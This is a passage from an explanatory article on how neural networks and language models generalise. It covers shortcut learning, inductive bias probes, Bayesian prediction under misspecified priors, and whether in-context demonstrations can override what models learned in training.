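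Simplicity bias may also explain *shortcut learning*, a term from the title of a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data but fails under other conditions. If a shortcut is simpler than the rule the developers intended, a network that prefers simple functions will tend to learn the shortcut. This explanation attributes shortcut learning mostly to the learner, but later work shows that much also depends on the data.

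### How varied data can defeat a shortcut

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task with two perfect solutions. Each sequence consists of filler, a trigger word, an output word, more filler, and the trigger again. The network must then produce the output word. One solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the word after it, which works in any sequence. Researchers call the mechanism that does this an *induction head*.

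The shortcut works because the two stretches of filler within each training sequence always had the same length. If each stretch is three words long, the first trigger is at position 4, the output word at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. In general, if the second trigger is at position T, the output word is at position (T + 1)/2. A network can therefore score 100% in training by copying from the middle of the sequence, regardless of what the words are.

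If the first stretch is instead one word long and the second is five, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the output word is at position 3. The shortcut copies position 5, which holds filler. Kawata and colleagues counted how often networks made this mistake, copying from the position that would have been correct if the stretches were the same length.

The remedy was to vary the filler length from one sequence to the next while keeping the two stretches within each sequence equal. The shortcut still fitted every training example, but with enough variety the networks learned the general rule.

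This happens because the two solutions build up differently during training. The shortcut is a collection of separate links, such as "from position 9, look at position 5" and "from position 11, look at position 6". Each of these links gets stronger only from sequences of one particular length. The other solution links a trigger to the word after its earlier appearance, and that link gets stronger with every sequence that contains the trigger, whatever its length.

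Kawata and colleagues measure this balance with a ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, then

R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] ÷ Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ].

The top of the fraction reflects the strongest single position link, and the bottom reflects the general rule. Dividing by ℓ accounts for the weaker signal from longer sequences. R is 1 if every filler has length 3, and about 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. The researchers proved that the network learns the general rule when R is low enough and fails on some unequal sequences when R is too high. The threshold falls in proportion to the number of different trigger words, because each trigger's link then gets a smaller share of the examples.

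The proof covers a one-layer network after a single large training step on each of its two sets of weights, with some of the work of finding the previous word already done for it. But a three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same shift, though less sharply. So a network may not rely on a regularity even if it holds throughout training, because the network may have learned another rule that the same data supported more strongly.

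### How wide the training range has to be

In the copying task, variety meant a range of lengths, but for models that learn from examples in the prompt, it can mean a range of tasks. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and found that the number affected whether the models could solve new tasks from the same range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up to study what it takes to solve tasks outside that range.

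Each of their tasks is a hidden list of ten numbers, w. The prompt contains about 50 example inputs x with answers y = w·x, found by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding the results. The model has to work out the answer for the last input. Every w has length 1, so each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained 12 models, each only on the cone of directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. The angles ranged from 15 to 180 degrees, and 180 degrees includes every direction.

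Models trained on tasks from a cone with an angle below about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cone and worse outside it. Above that threshold, models did about equally well in every direction, including directions almost opposite to the centre of the cone. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three or ten layers, but rose to about 135 degrees when the examples contained random noise.

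The prompts contained enough evidence to correct the narrowly trained models' assumption that the task lay inside the cone. Without noise, ten suitable examples determine w exactly, and the prompts contained several times that many. The assumption was not absolute, however, since from 45 degrees upwards the models made smaller errors on nearly opposite tasks than an ideal predictor that gave zero probability to tasks outside the cone.

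The same specialisation helped for tasks inside the cone, because a learner whose assumptions fit the task needs less evidence to identify it. When the prompt contained only a few examples, models with narrow training were more accurate than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the direction of w.

A model above the 120-degree threshold has seen most of the space, because a cone that wide contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The threshold is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But the share of directions seen doesn't fully explain the threshold, which was about the same in three dimensions as in ten even though the unseen share was about four times as large in three.

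Models needed both a wide cone and many training tasks to succeed everywhere. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, varying the cone's angle and using between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Models trained on few tasks fitted their training data but failed on new tasks, even within the cone. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cone succeeded only within it.

Variety also has to be of the right kind. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, or when answers depended on the inputs in a different way. In one experiment, the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. Developers of a general-purpose model can add the kinds of variety they think of, but a later situation may differ in some other way.

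### Testing which structure a model has learned

In these small experiments, researchers know which rules could have produced the right answers, and can build test cases that separate them. This is harder with a model that has many possible uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a general method, the *inductive bias probe*. It tests whether a model's way of generalising fits a particular *world model*, a description of the situation behind the data. In the board game Othello, for example, the data are lists of moves and the situation behind them is the position on the board. The probe has four steps:

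1. Choose a world model that assigns every input to a state. In Othello, two lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same state.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For Othello, each board gets a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
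4. Give each copy new inputs and compare its answers in pairs.

Boards outside the small dataset have no correct answer, so the probe can't measure accuracy on them. It measures how often a copy gives the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and how often it gives different answers to two inputs with different states. Both measures are needed because a model that gave every input the same answer would be perfect on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues scale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

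They applied the probe to Othello and to a simpler task, in which something moves along a line of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The models saw only the calls, and the state was the frog's position. For comparison, the researchers also ran the probe on networks with no pretraining. The transformer's scores were as follows:

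| Task | Pretraining | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with five positions | No | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line with five positions | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | No | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained models did well on their training task. Their top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. But pretraining on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat equal boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The results also depended on the model's design. Without pretraining, a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, scored only 0.23 on treating equal Othello boards alike, compared with the transformer's 0.71. Pretraining raised the recurrent network's score to 0.63.

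Vafa and colleagues then asked what the Othello models had learned to track instead. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In the probe, the models were more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if those boards allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because training rewarded the models for predicting the next move. Grouping boards by legal moves helps with that, but it can fail on a new task that depends on the whole board.

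The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Because orbital states vary continuously, they then compared the pattern of the model's answers with that of a predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. The two patterns matched poorly, with the model giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

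The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m)), which includes one of the masses, m, but not the distance. A predictor with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

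### Why a poor score does not prove that a model learned no world model

The main objection is that fine-tuning changes the model, so the probe may destroy what it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of testing the same kind of model. The first method left the network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity. On 50 new test sets, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same kind of formula applied directly to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the higher correlation. The second method was full fine-tuning, after which the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

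They also found a likely cause, which is that the star's mass varied in the pretraining data but never changed in the fine-tuning data. During fine-tuning, the network lost some information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass. It seems to have replaced a general method with one that worked well enough for a narrow set of examples.

This is strong evidence against treating the failed force predictions as proof that the original model contained no physics. It is a weaker objection to the whole study, because the narrow data came from the force test on our own solar system, while the search for formulas and the main probe used many simulated systems. Vafa and colleagues also have a reply to anyone who relies on linear formulas, which is that many different quantities may be readable from a network's activity, and finding one does not show that the network uses it. The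 model could contain information about force and still make little use of it in a new task.

How the experiment encoded positions may also explain part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that its internal map of space was still distorted, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Their own networks used continuous coordinates, and the one limited to two past positions represented force almost perfectly. However, their simulation was simpler, with a single planet and a star whose pull never varied.

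A low score is also evidence only against the world model that the researchers chose to test, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. When Liu and colleagues gave their network 100 past positions, it represented force less precisely but modeled ellipses very accurately. A single planet orbiting one fixed star does follow an ellipse, so assuming one was reasonable throughout training. It would stop being reasonable if another massive body came close. Liu and colleagues expect a network that fits ellipses to fail on such unfamiliar paths and one that computes forces to handle them, but they did not test this.

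## What an ideal predictor does when its assumptions are false

A network that fits ellipses can fail on an unfamiliar orbit without reasoning badly, because a predictor that reasoned perfectly from the same false assumption would also go wrong. Statisticians have worked out how large such a predictor's error is and when more evidence fails to remove it.

### Scoring forecasts in bits

*Log loss* is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability a forecaster gave to what then happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.8 gives 0.32 bits and 0.2 gives 2.32 bits. Pretraining lowers this loss on the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word.

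Some loss is unavoidable when outcomes are random. The lowest possible average loss is the *entropy* of the source, written H, and for a fair coin it is 1 bit a toss. A forecaster that uses probabilities Q when the true ones are P loses more than this, by an average of

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. This extra loss is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

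A *Bayesian* predictor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible explanation of the data. After every observation, it multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of the observation under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called its *belief*, a technical term that doesn't imply a mind. Its forecast is the average of the explanations' predictions, weighted by belief. If each explanation is true as often as its prior probability indicates, no other method has a lower average log loss.

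The *support* of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives more than zero probability. *Misspecification* means that the true source of the data lies outside the support. Updating can't repair this, because it only multiplies the prior probabilities, and zero times anything is zero. *Which misspecifications persist* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) points out that a purely Bayesian agent can never assign positive probability to a process outside its support, so the standard theory predicts that every misspecification lasts forever.

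### A fair coin that the predictor has ruled out

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a predictor that is certain a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and initially treats the two as equally likely. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every tail divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4 to the power (heads minus tails).

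Suppose the coin is actually fair. Before the first toss, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is correct. After 6 heads and 4 tails, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 bias, so it gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 16/17 + 0.2 × 1/17, or about 0.76. After the same tosses, a predictor that started with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely would give (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.58, which is much closer to the true probability of 0.5.

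More tosses make the predictor more certain without improving its predictions. The typical gap between the numbers of heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 37% chance that the gap is at least 10, which is enough to give odds of at least a million to one in favour of either 0.2 or 0.8. Which of the two is favoured is pure luck. A statistician's blog post, *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), uses the name "Berk's paradox" for this situation, in which two explanations are equally good but belief goes almost entirely to one of them.

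Once the forecast is close to 0.2 or 0.8, the predictor loses about 0.32 bits on half of the tosses and about 2.32 on the other half, an average of 1.32. A forecast of 0.5, which is correct for a fair coin, would lose 1 bit per toss. The difference of 0.32 bits per toss doesn't shrink with more tosses. The predictor also underestimates its loss, because a forecast of 0.8 would lose only 0.72 bits on average if heads really had a probability of 0.8.

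The coin doesn't have to be exactly fair for this to happen. If its true bias is 0.6, the predictor eventually settles on 0.8 and keeps incurring an extra loss of 0.15 bits on every toss. It also takes longer to settle. After 50 tosses, the chance that it does not favour 0.8 is still about one in ten, compared with less than one in ten thousand if the true bias were 0.8.

### Where belief settles

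Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no assumed explanation is true, under certain conditions belief ends up confined to a particular set of explanations after a very large number of observations. The set can contain more than one explanation, and belief may never settle on one of them, as with the fair coin. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with noting that this set contains the explanations with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which belief converges on a single point.

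The explanation with the smallest divergence from the truth can differ from the one with the numerically closest probability. Suppose that a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the predictor considers only 1% and 25%. Although 1% is numerically closer, its divergence is 0.21 bits and that of 25% is 0.10, so the predictor settles on 25%. The 1% explanation treats heads as nearly impossible, so it loses 6.6 bits whenever heads comes up, which outweighs its small advantage on tails.

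*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result that covers very large sets of explanations. Belief concentrates near the explanations in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the nearest explanation, and the set of explanations is not too complex for the amount of data.

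These conditions matter in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen tried to fit curves to data in which half of the points scattered randomly around a flat line and the other half all sat at a single point on it. Their predictor wrongly assumed that the scatter was equal everywhere. Although the flat line was in its support, had a substantial prior probability and was the nearest explanation, the predictor still favoured wiggly curves that predicted badly after 100 points. In experiments with a limited number of possible curves, it eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than with a correct model.

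The same predictor did well the whole time when measured by log loss. Its forecast was an average of many curves, and that average fitted better than any single curve in the support. Likewise, before the first toss, the coin predictor got the right answer by averaging two wrong ones. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the coin problem disappears if the support includes every bias from 0.2 to 0.8, because the averages are then among the explanations. Their more general remedy gives each observation less weight by raising its probability to a power below 1 before multiplying. For the curves, their method gave a power of about 0.4.

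### A transformer tested outside its training family

These results describe an ideal predictor. Testing whether a trained network behaves like one requires knowing exactly which assumptions its training data satisfies, so in *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) generated all the data themselves. They trained small transformers on sequences from a family of sources, drawing new parameters for every sequence. Because the parameters of one sequence don't help predict the next, a network can learn only what all the sequences share.

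They compared each network with a predictor they call *informed Bayes*. It is given the family and the distribution of its parameters, and it infers each sequence's parameters by Bayesian updating. On new sequences from the training family, informed Bayes has the lowest possible average log loss. Training pushes a network to lower the same loss, so it is not surprising that the networks came close to informed Bayes there. Training does not directly constrain what a network does on sequences from outside the family, so tests on those sequences are more informative.

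The main test used what Feder and Urbanke call a *product source*, which works like two dials with eight positions each. Every token gives both positions, so there are 64 possible tokens. Each dial's next position depends only on its own current position, according to a table of probabilities that stays fixed for the whole sequence. A predictor built to treat the dials as independent has to learn two 8 × 8 tables with 112 free numbers in total, while one without that assumption has to learn a 64 × 64 table with 4,032.

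In the test, the researchers shuffled the 64 labels at random and used the same shuffle for the whole sequence. The dials turned as before and the source was exactly as predictable, but a label that used to mean "3 and 5" might now mean "7 and 1". Neither predictor received any information about the shuffle.

A smaller example shows why shuffling destroys the structure. Suppose there are two lights, each off (0) or on (1), so that the tokens are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The left light never changes, and the right one is random at every step. If the left light starts off, the sequence contains only 00 and 01, in random order, and the best achievable loss is 1 bit a token. If the labels 01 and 11 are then swapped, the sequence contains only 00 and 11, so the two lights always match. A predictor with a fixed assumption that the lights are independent can't represent this match. Each light on its own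 behaves like a fair coin, so the predictor gives all four tokens a probability of 1/4. Its loss is 2 bits a token instead of 1, however long the sequence runs.

The same reasoning gives the lasting loss for the dials. U and V are the current positions as read from the labels, and U′ and V′ are the next ones.

1. A predictor that assumes independent dials multiplies a forecast for U′ based on U by a forecast for V′ based on V. Multiplying probabilities adds their log losses.
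2. With unlimited data, the best it can do is learn how often each value of U′ follows each value of U, and the same for V. Its loss is then H(U′|U) + H(V′|V), where H(U′|U) is the entropy that remains in U′ once U is known.
3. A predictor that knows the true rule uses both current positions to forecast both next ones, and loses H(U′,V′|U,V).
4. The lasting extra loss is the difference, H(U′|U) + H(V′|V) − H(U′,V′|U,V).

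For the lights, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In general, the extra loss is the information in three relationships that the predictor ignores: how V helps to predict U′, how U helps to predict V′, and how U′ and V′ depend on each other once U and V are known. Under the training labels, all three are absent, so the extra loss is zero.

Feder and Urbanke calculated this limit for their test sources before looking at the networks' results. When the dials were more predictable, the limit averaged 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes was losing 2.299 bits more than necessary, slightly above the limit because it was still learning. The excess loss was 2.309 bits for a two-layer transformer, and 2.300 and 2.305 for two larger, four-layer networks. When the dials were less predictable, the limit was 0.966 bits, and the excess losses were 1.039 for informed Bayes and 1.040 for the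 two-layer network.

An excess loss of 2.24 bits is large for this source. Blind guessing among 64 tokens gives a loss of 6 bits, and a forecaster with a complete description of the shuffled source would have a loss of 3.11, so a predictor can improve on guessing by at most 2.89 bits. One that assumes independent dials, as informed Bayes does, can improve by only 0.66. A predictor without that assumption might have done no better in this test, because it would have had to estimate 4,032 numbers from 1,024 tokens. In a longer sequence, however, its loss would have kept falling, unlike that of informed Bayes.

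Unlike the narrow coin predictor, informed Bayes ends up with suitably vague forecasts here. In the long run, the average entropy of its forecasts equals its actual loss. It is therefore right about how uncertain the next token is given its assumptions, but its forecasts don't show that a false assumption is the cause of that uncertainty. Whether a model can detect that its assumption is false is a separate question.

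### How fast the match appears, and where it fails

The networks matched informed Bayes less closely early in the sequence. After 32 tokens with shuffled labels, the two-layer network's loss was 0.21 bits higher than that of informed Bayes, and the four-layer networks' loss was 0.06 bits higher. A small network can therefore predict worse early in a sequence than its assumptions alone would explain, and match the ideal predictor later.

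Feder and Urbanke also trained two networks on coin tosses, one with only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other with biases across the full range from 0 to 1. When the coin had a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network lost 2.293 bits less than the second over 256 predictions, almost exactly the 2.290 bits that Bayesian calculation gives. When the coin is fair, a predictor that has settled on one of the two biases loses that advantage in about seven tosses.

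Both networks then received tosses from a coin with a bias of 0.4. The network trained on every bias matched its ideal counterpart and by the end was losing only 0.003 bits a toss. The narrow network was losing 0.130 bits, a little less than the 0.151 bits of the ideal predictor with the same assumption. Its predictions therefore still mostly followed the false assumption, though not quite as strictly as a Bayesian's would. The same was true of the models that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow ranges of tasks.

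One possible reason the dial and coin results differed is that the test data looked more unusual for the coins. A coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 almost never gives 40 heads in 100 tosses, so the narrow network's training included almost no such counts. With shuffled labels, each dial on its own could still look like an ordinary, rather unpredictable dial. Feder and Urbanke did not test this explanation.

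### When the source changes partway through

A predictor can also be wrong to assume that the source stays the same. Suppose the narrow coin predictor is given 128 tosses with a bias of 0.2, and the bias then changes to 0.8. By the time of the change, there have been about 77 more tails than heads, so the odds in favour of 0.2 are about 4⁷⁷ to 1. The surplus of tails then shrinks by an average of 0.6 per toss, so it takes roughly another 128 tosses for the odds to be even again. If the change comes after 64 tosses, it takes only about 64 more.

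The narrow coin network followed this pattern loosely. At toss 256, it was still losing 0.60 bits a toss after the late change, but less than 0.001 after the early one. It moved away from the old bias somewhat sooner than an ideal predictor, and 100 tosses after the late change it was losing 0.17 fewer bits a toss than that predictor. A learner that assumes the task is stable should find an old rule harder to drop after more practice. Crooks and McNeil's students did too, although that doesn't prove they were doing anything like this calculation.

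Feder and Urbanke ran the same kind of test on the dials. After 256 tokens, they replaced the table of one dial or of both. The networks had never seen a source change. Informed Bayes went on combining old and new evidence as if nothing had happened. For a predictor that treats the dials separately, the extra losses simply add up, so two new tables should cost exactly twice as much as one. The results after 1,024 tokens, for the more predictable dials and the two-layer network, were as follows:

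| Test source | Extra loss of informed Bayes (bits) | Extra loss of transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One new table | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new tables | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| Shuffled labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |

One new table added 0.173 bits to the network's loss, and two added 0.350, very close to double. This doubling is evidence that the network kept treating the dials as independent, but any predictor that handles the two dials separately and in the same way would show it, Bayesian or not. The evidence that the network adapted at the Bayesian rate is the close match between the two columns.

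The loss caused by new tables shrinks as new evidence outweighs the old, because those tables are within the support. But the shuffled labels are outside it, and most of the loss they cause is permanent.

### Tokens with no history

The structure a network learns also determines what it does when a sequence contains no direct evidence. Feder and Urbanke compared how networks trained on two different families behaved when a token appeared for the first time, so that nothing in the sequence showed what tends to follow it.

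In one family, some tokens were more common than others after every token, so what had followed one token helped predict what would follow another. After 64 tokens in one of the settings, informed Bayes did 0.799 bits better than blind guessing, and an eight-layer transformer did 0.793 bits better. In the other family, what had followed one token did not help predict what would follow another. Informed Bayes guessed blindly there, and the transformer trained on that family did almost the same, with a loss less than 0.001 bits higher. A simple predictor that relied on how often each token had appeared lost 0.34 bits more than blind guessing.

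Each network thus used evidence from other tokens only if that evidence was useful in its training family. Each was tested on its own family, so none of this was a mistake. The networks would probably make mistakes if tested on each other's families, but Feder and Urbanke did not report trying this.

### What a wider training family costs

When the truth lies outside the support, the obvious remedy is to widen the support. Feder and Urbanke tried this with *pooled training*, in which each sequence came from one of three families and nothing indicated which. Informed Bayes then treats the family as one more unknown. It runs one predictor for each family and weights their forecasts by how well each has predicted the sequence so far.

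An ideal predictor loses little by not knowing which family a sequence comes from. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is at least a third of what the right family's own predictor gives, so its total loss is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, higher. Assuming the wrong family can add more than that on every token, as with the shuffled labels. In the first four predictions, not knowing the family added 0.18 bits to the loss of informed Bayes and 0.21 bits to that of the two-layer networks.

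Pooling should also help with the shuffled labels. Two of the three families give some probability to every 64 × 64 table, including the shuffled ones, so an ideal predictor with the pooled prior would eventually learn them. Feder and Urbanke ran the shuffling test only on networks trained on just the product source, so it is unknown whether a pooled network would recover.

Real networks have more trouble using a wider family than an ideal predictor does. In another experiment, with dials of two and eight positions, the labels had a new random meaning in every training sequence. Informed Bayes considers all 259,459,200 distinct ways of reading them, and after 1,024 tokens it lost only 0.038 bits more than necessary. Eight-layer networks came close, at 0.040 bits. Two-layer networks with a quarter of the training lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly more than the 0.124 bits of a predictor that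 ignores the dials. Their training data contained the right family, but they were too small or trained too little to make much use of it. On a different task, Goddard and colleagues found training-range thresholds, which show that the training data must also vary widely enough.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) proved a more general guarantee in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*. A large enough transformer with enough pretraining on a mix of easy and hard tasks learns a new task from the examples in its prompt at the best possible rate for that task's difficulty, even when the mix of tasks differs from training. But their error bound depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes, which is infinite if the new mix includes tasks that had zero probability in training. The guarantee therefore covers only changes in how common the training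 tasks are.

### Do language models learn from prompts like a Bayesian?

Feder and Urbanke suggest that their results carry over to language models, so that the assumptions of a model's training family would keep making its predictions worse on unfamiliar text, however long the prompt. They did not test this. Their largest network had 26 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, and their sources had at most 64 symbols. They also acknowledge that matching losses don't establish that a network performs a Bayesian calculation internally. A network could make nearly the same forecasts in some other way and behave differently on untested inputs.

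Tests on actual language models have had mixed results. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, started from a requirement that every Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have reported their results. A predictor can forecast patient 100's result directly. It can also invent results for patients 51 to 99, add them to the data, forecast from the combined data, and average the forecasts over many repetitions. The two answers must agree, because invented results contain no new information.

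Falck and colleagues tested this on models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models met the requirement when they generated 25 more, but they failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on simple sentences about symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

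That conclusion is sound for an exact Bayesian predictor, but the test is demanding. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of going off course at each step will probably do so somewhere in a long run of invented data, so they kept the runs short and removed outliers. The failures show that the models' forecasts were inconsistent, but not how a model treats real evidence against something it learned in training, which matters most when its assumptions are false.

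Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this more directly by showing language models tosses of biased coins. The models often started with a skewed prior but then updated broadly as a Bayesian would, and most of their errors came from the prior. If this holds more widely, enough examples should correct even a strong false assumption, unless it rules out the truth.

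*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin tosses, one per turn, and compared their forecasts with those of a Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones frequently became too confident. This overconfidence could come from faulty updating or, as the predictor limited to 0.2 and 0.8 shows, from correct updating of a prior that gives high probability to strongly biased coins. Comparing the forecasts with those from a single reference prior can't distinguish between these explanations.

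The question is still open. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes starting with the more basic question of whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent enough to count as beliefs at all. It tests this both within one conversation and across separate ones.

The evidence from small transformers and from language models conflicts less than it seems to. Feder and Urbanke could calculate what an ideal predictor would do because they had specified the whole training family. Nobody can do that for the text a language model learns from. Feder and Urbanke expect the network to stop matching the ideal predictor when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, because there is then no informed Bayes for it to imitate. For a language model, the theory gives a reason to expect that some false assumptions will survive any number of examples, but it doesn't show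 which ones.

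## When examples in the prompt contradict what a model learned in training

To find out which assumptions examples can correct in a language model, researchers write prompts whose demonstrations contradict something the model learned in training.

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every hostile one labelled "positive", followed by a new favourable review with no label. The examples imply the answer "negative", so a model that answers "positive" is relying on what it learned in training instead.

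Following the demonstrations doesn't prove that the model learned a new rule from them. Its training data may have included reversed meanings, for example in jokes or games, and the prompt may only have selected a rule the model already had. An ideal Bayesian predictor can only select among rules it already has, so overriding a prior means selecting a rule that was very improbable before the demonstrations.

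### How many demonstrations it takes

If each demonstration favours the new rule over the old one by a factor of r, then after n demonstrations

odds for the new rule = prior odds × rⁿ.

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the reversed rule, and that labels are sometimes wrong. A label that fits the reversed rule has a probability of 0.8 if that rule applies and 0.2 if the ordinary one does, so each demonstration with such a label multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed rule by 4. Five of them multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. But if the reversed rule's prior probability is zero, no number of demonstrations will raise it.

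With these illustrative numbers, a model needs ten demonstrations to overcome prior odds of a million to 1 against the reversed rule, and 15 to overcome odds of a billion to 1. A failed test is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that still uses the ordinary rule after eight demonstrations could have given the reversed rule a tiny probability or none at all.

The factor r also depends on which explanations are being compared. Someone might have assigned the labels at random, in which case each label has a probability of 0.5 and the ordinary meaning is still the best guide to the new review. Each demonstration then favours the reversed rule over random labelling by a factor of only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the reversed rule, it takes about 15 demonstrations to reach even odds.

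### Random labels and reversed labels

Early experiments suggested that it hardly matters whether the labels in a prompt are correct. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones usually lowered the models' scores by no more than five percentage points. Replacing them with unrelated English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the text. The researchers concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

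Random labels are a weak test of whether a prompt can override a prior, because they don't support any other rule. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct. In the calculation above, each correct label cancels an incorrect one, so the odds stay where they started and the model should keep the ordinary rule.

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did better than with no demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions it kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. However, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't point to any particular alternative rule, so the model had little to follow.

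In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels on the examples in their prompts, using 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so on a task with two labels, a model that followed the reversal would score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while small models mostly stayed at or above 50%. The researchers concluded that the ability to override what models learned in training emerges as models get larger.

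For the largest GPT-3 model, which both studies included, that conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Min and colleagues, who found the same indifference to labels in models with up to 175 billion parameters. The model did not follow the reversed labels in Wei and colleagues' study either. Its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, so they grouped it with the "small" models.

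The GPT-3 result also shows that size is not the only factor. The best evidence that scale matters comes from Google's PaLM models, which were trained on the same data at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when the labels were reversed. But versions with *instruction tuning*, or further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never did worse than guessing.

### Small models that partly switch

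*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) claims that small models cannot reverse labels at all. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

This rate is always zero because an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. For a favourable review, the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". Even a model that reversed every label perfectly would score zero.

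The study's other figures are more informative. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of film reviews:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label, after correct demonstrations | 82.7% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| True label, after reversed demonstrations | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Reversed label, after reversed demonstrations | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |

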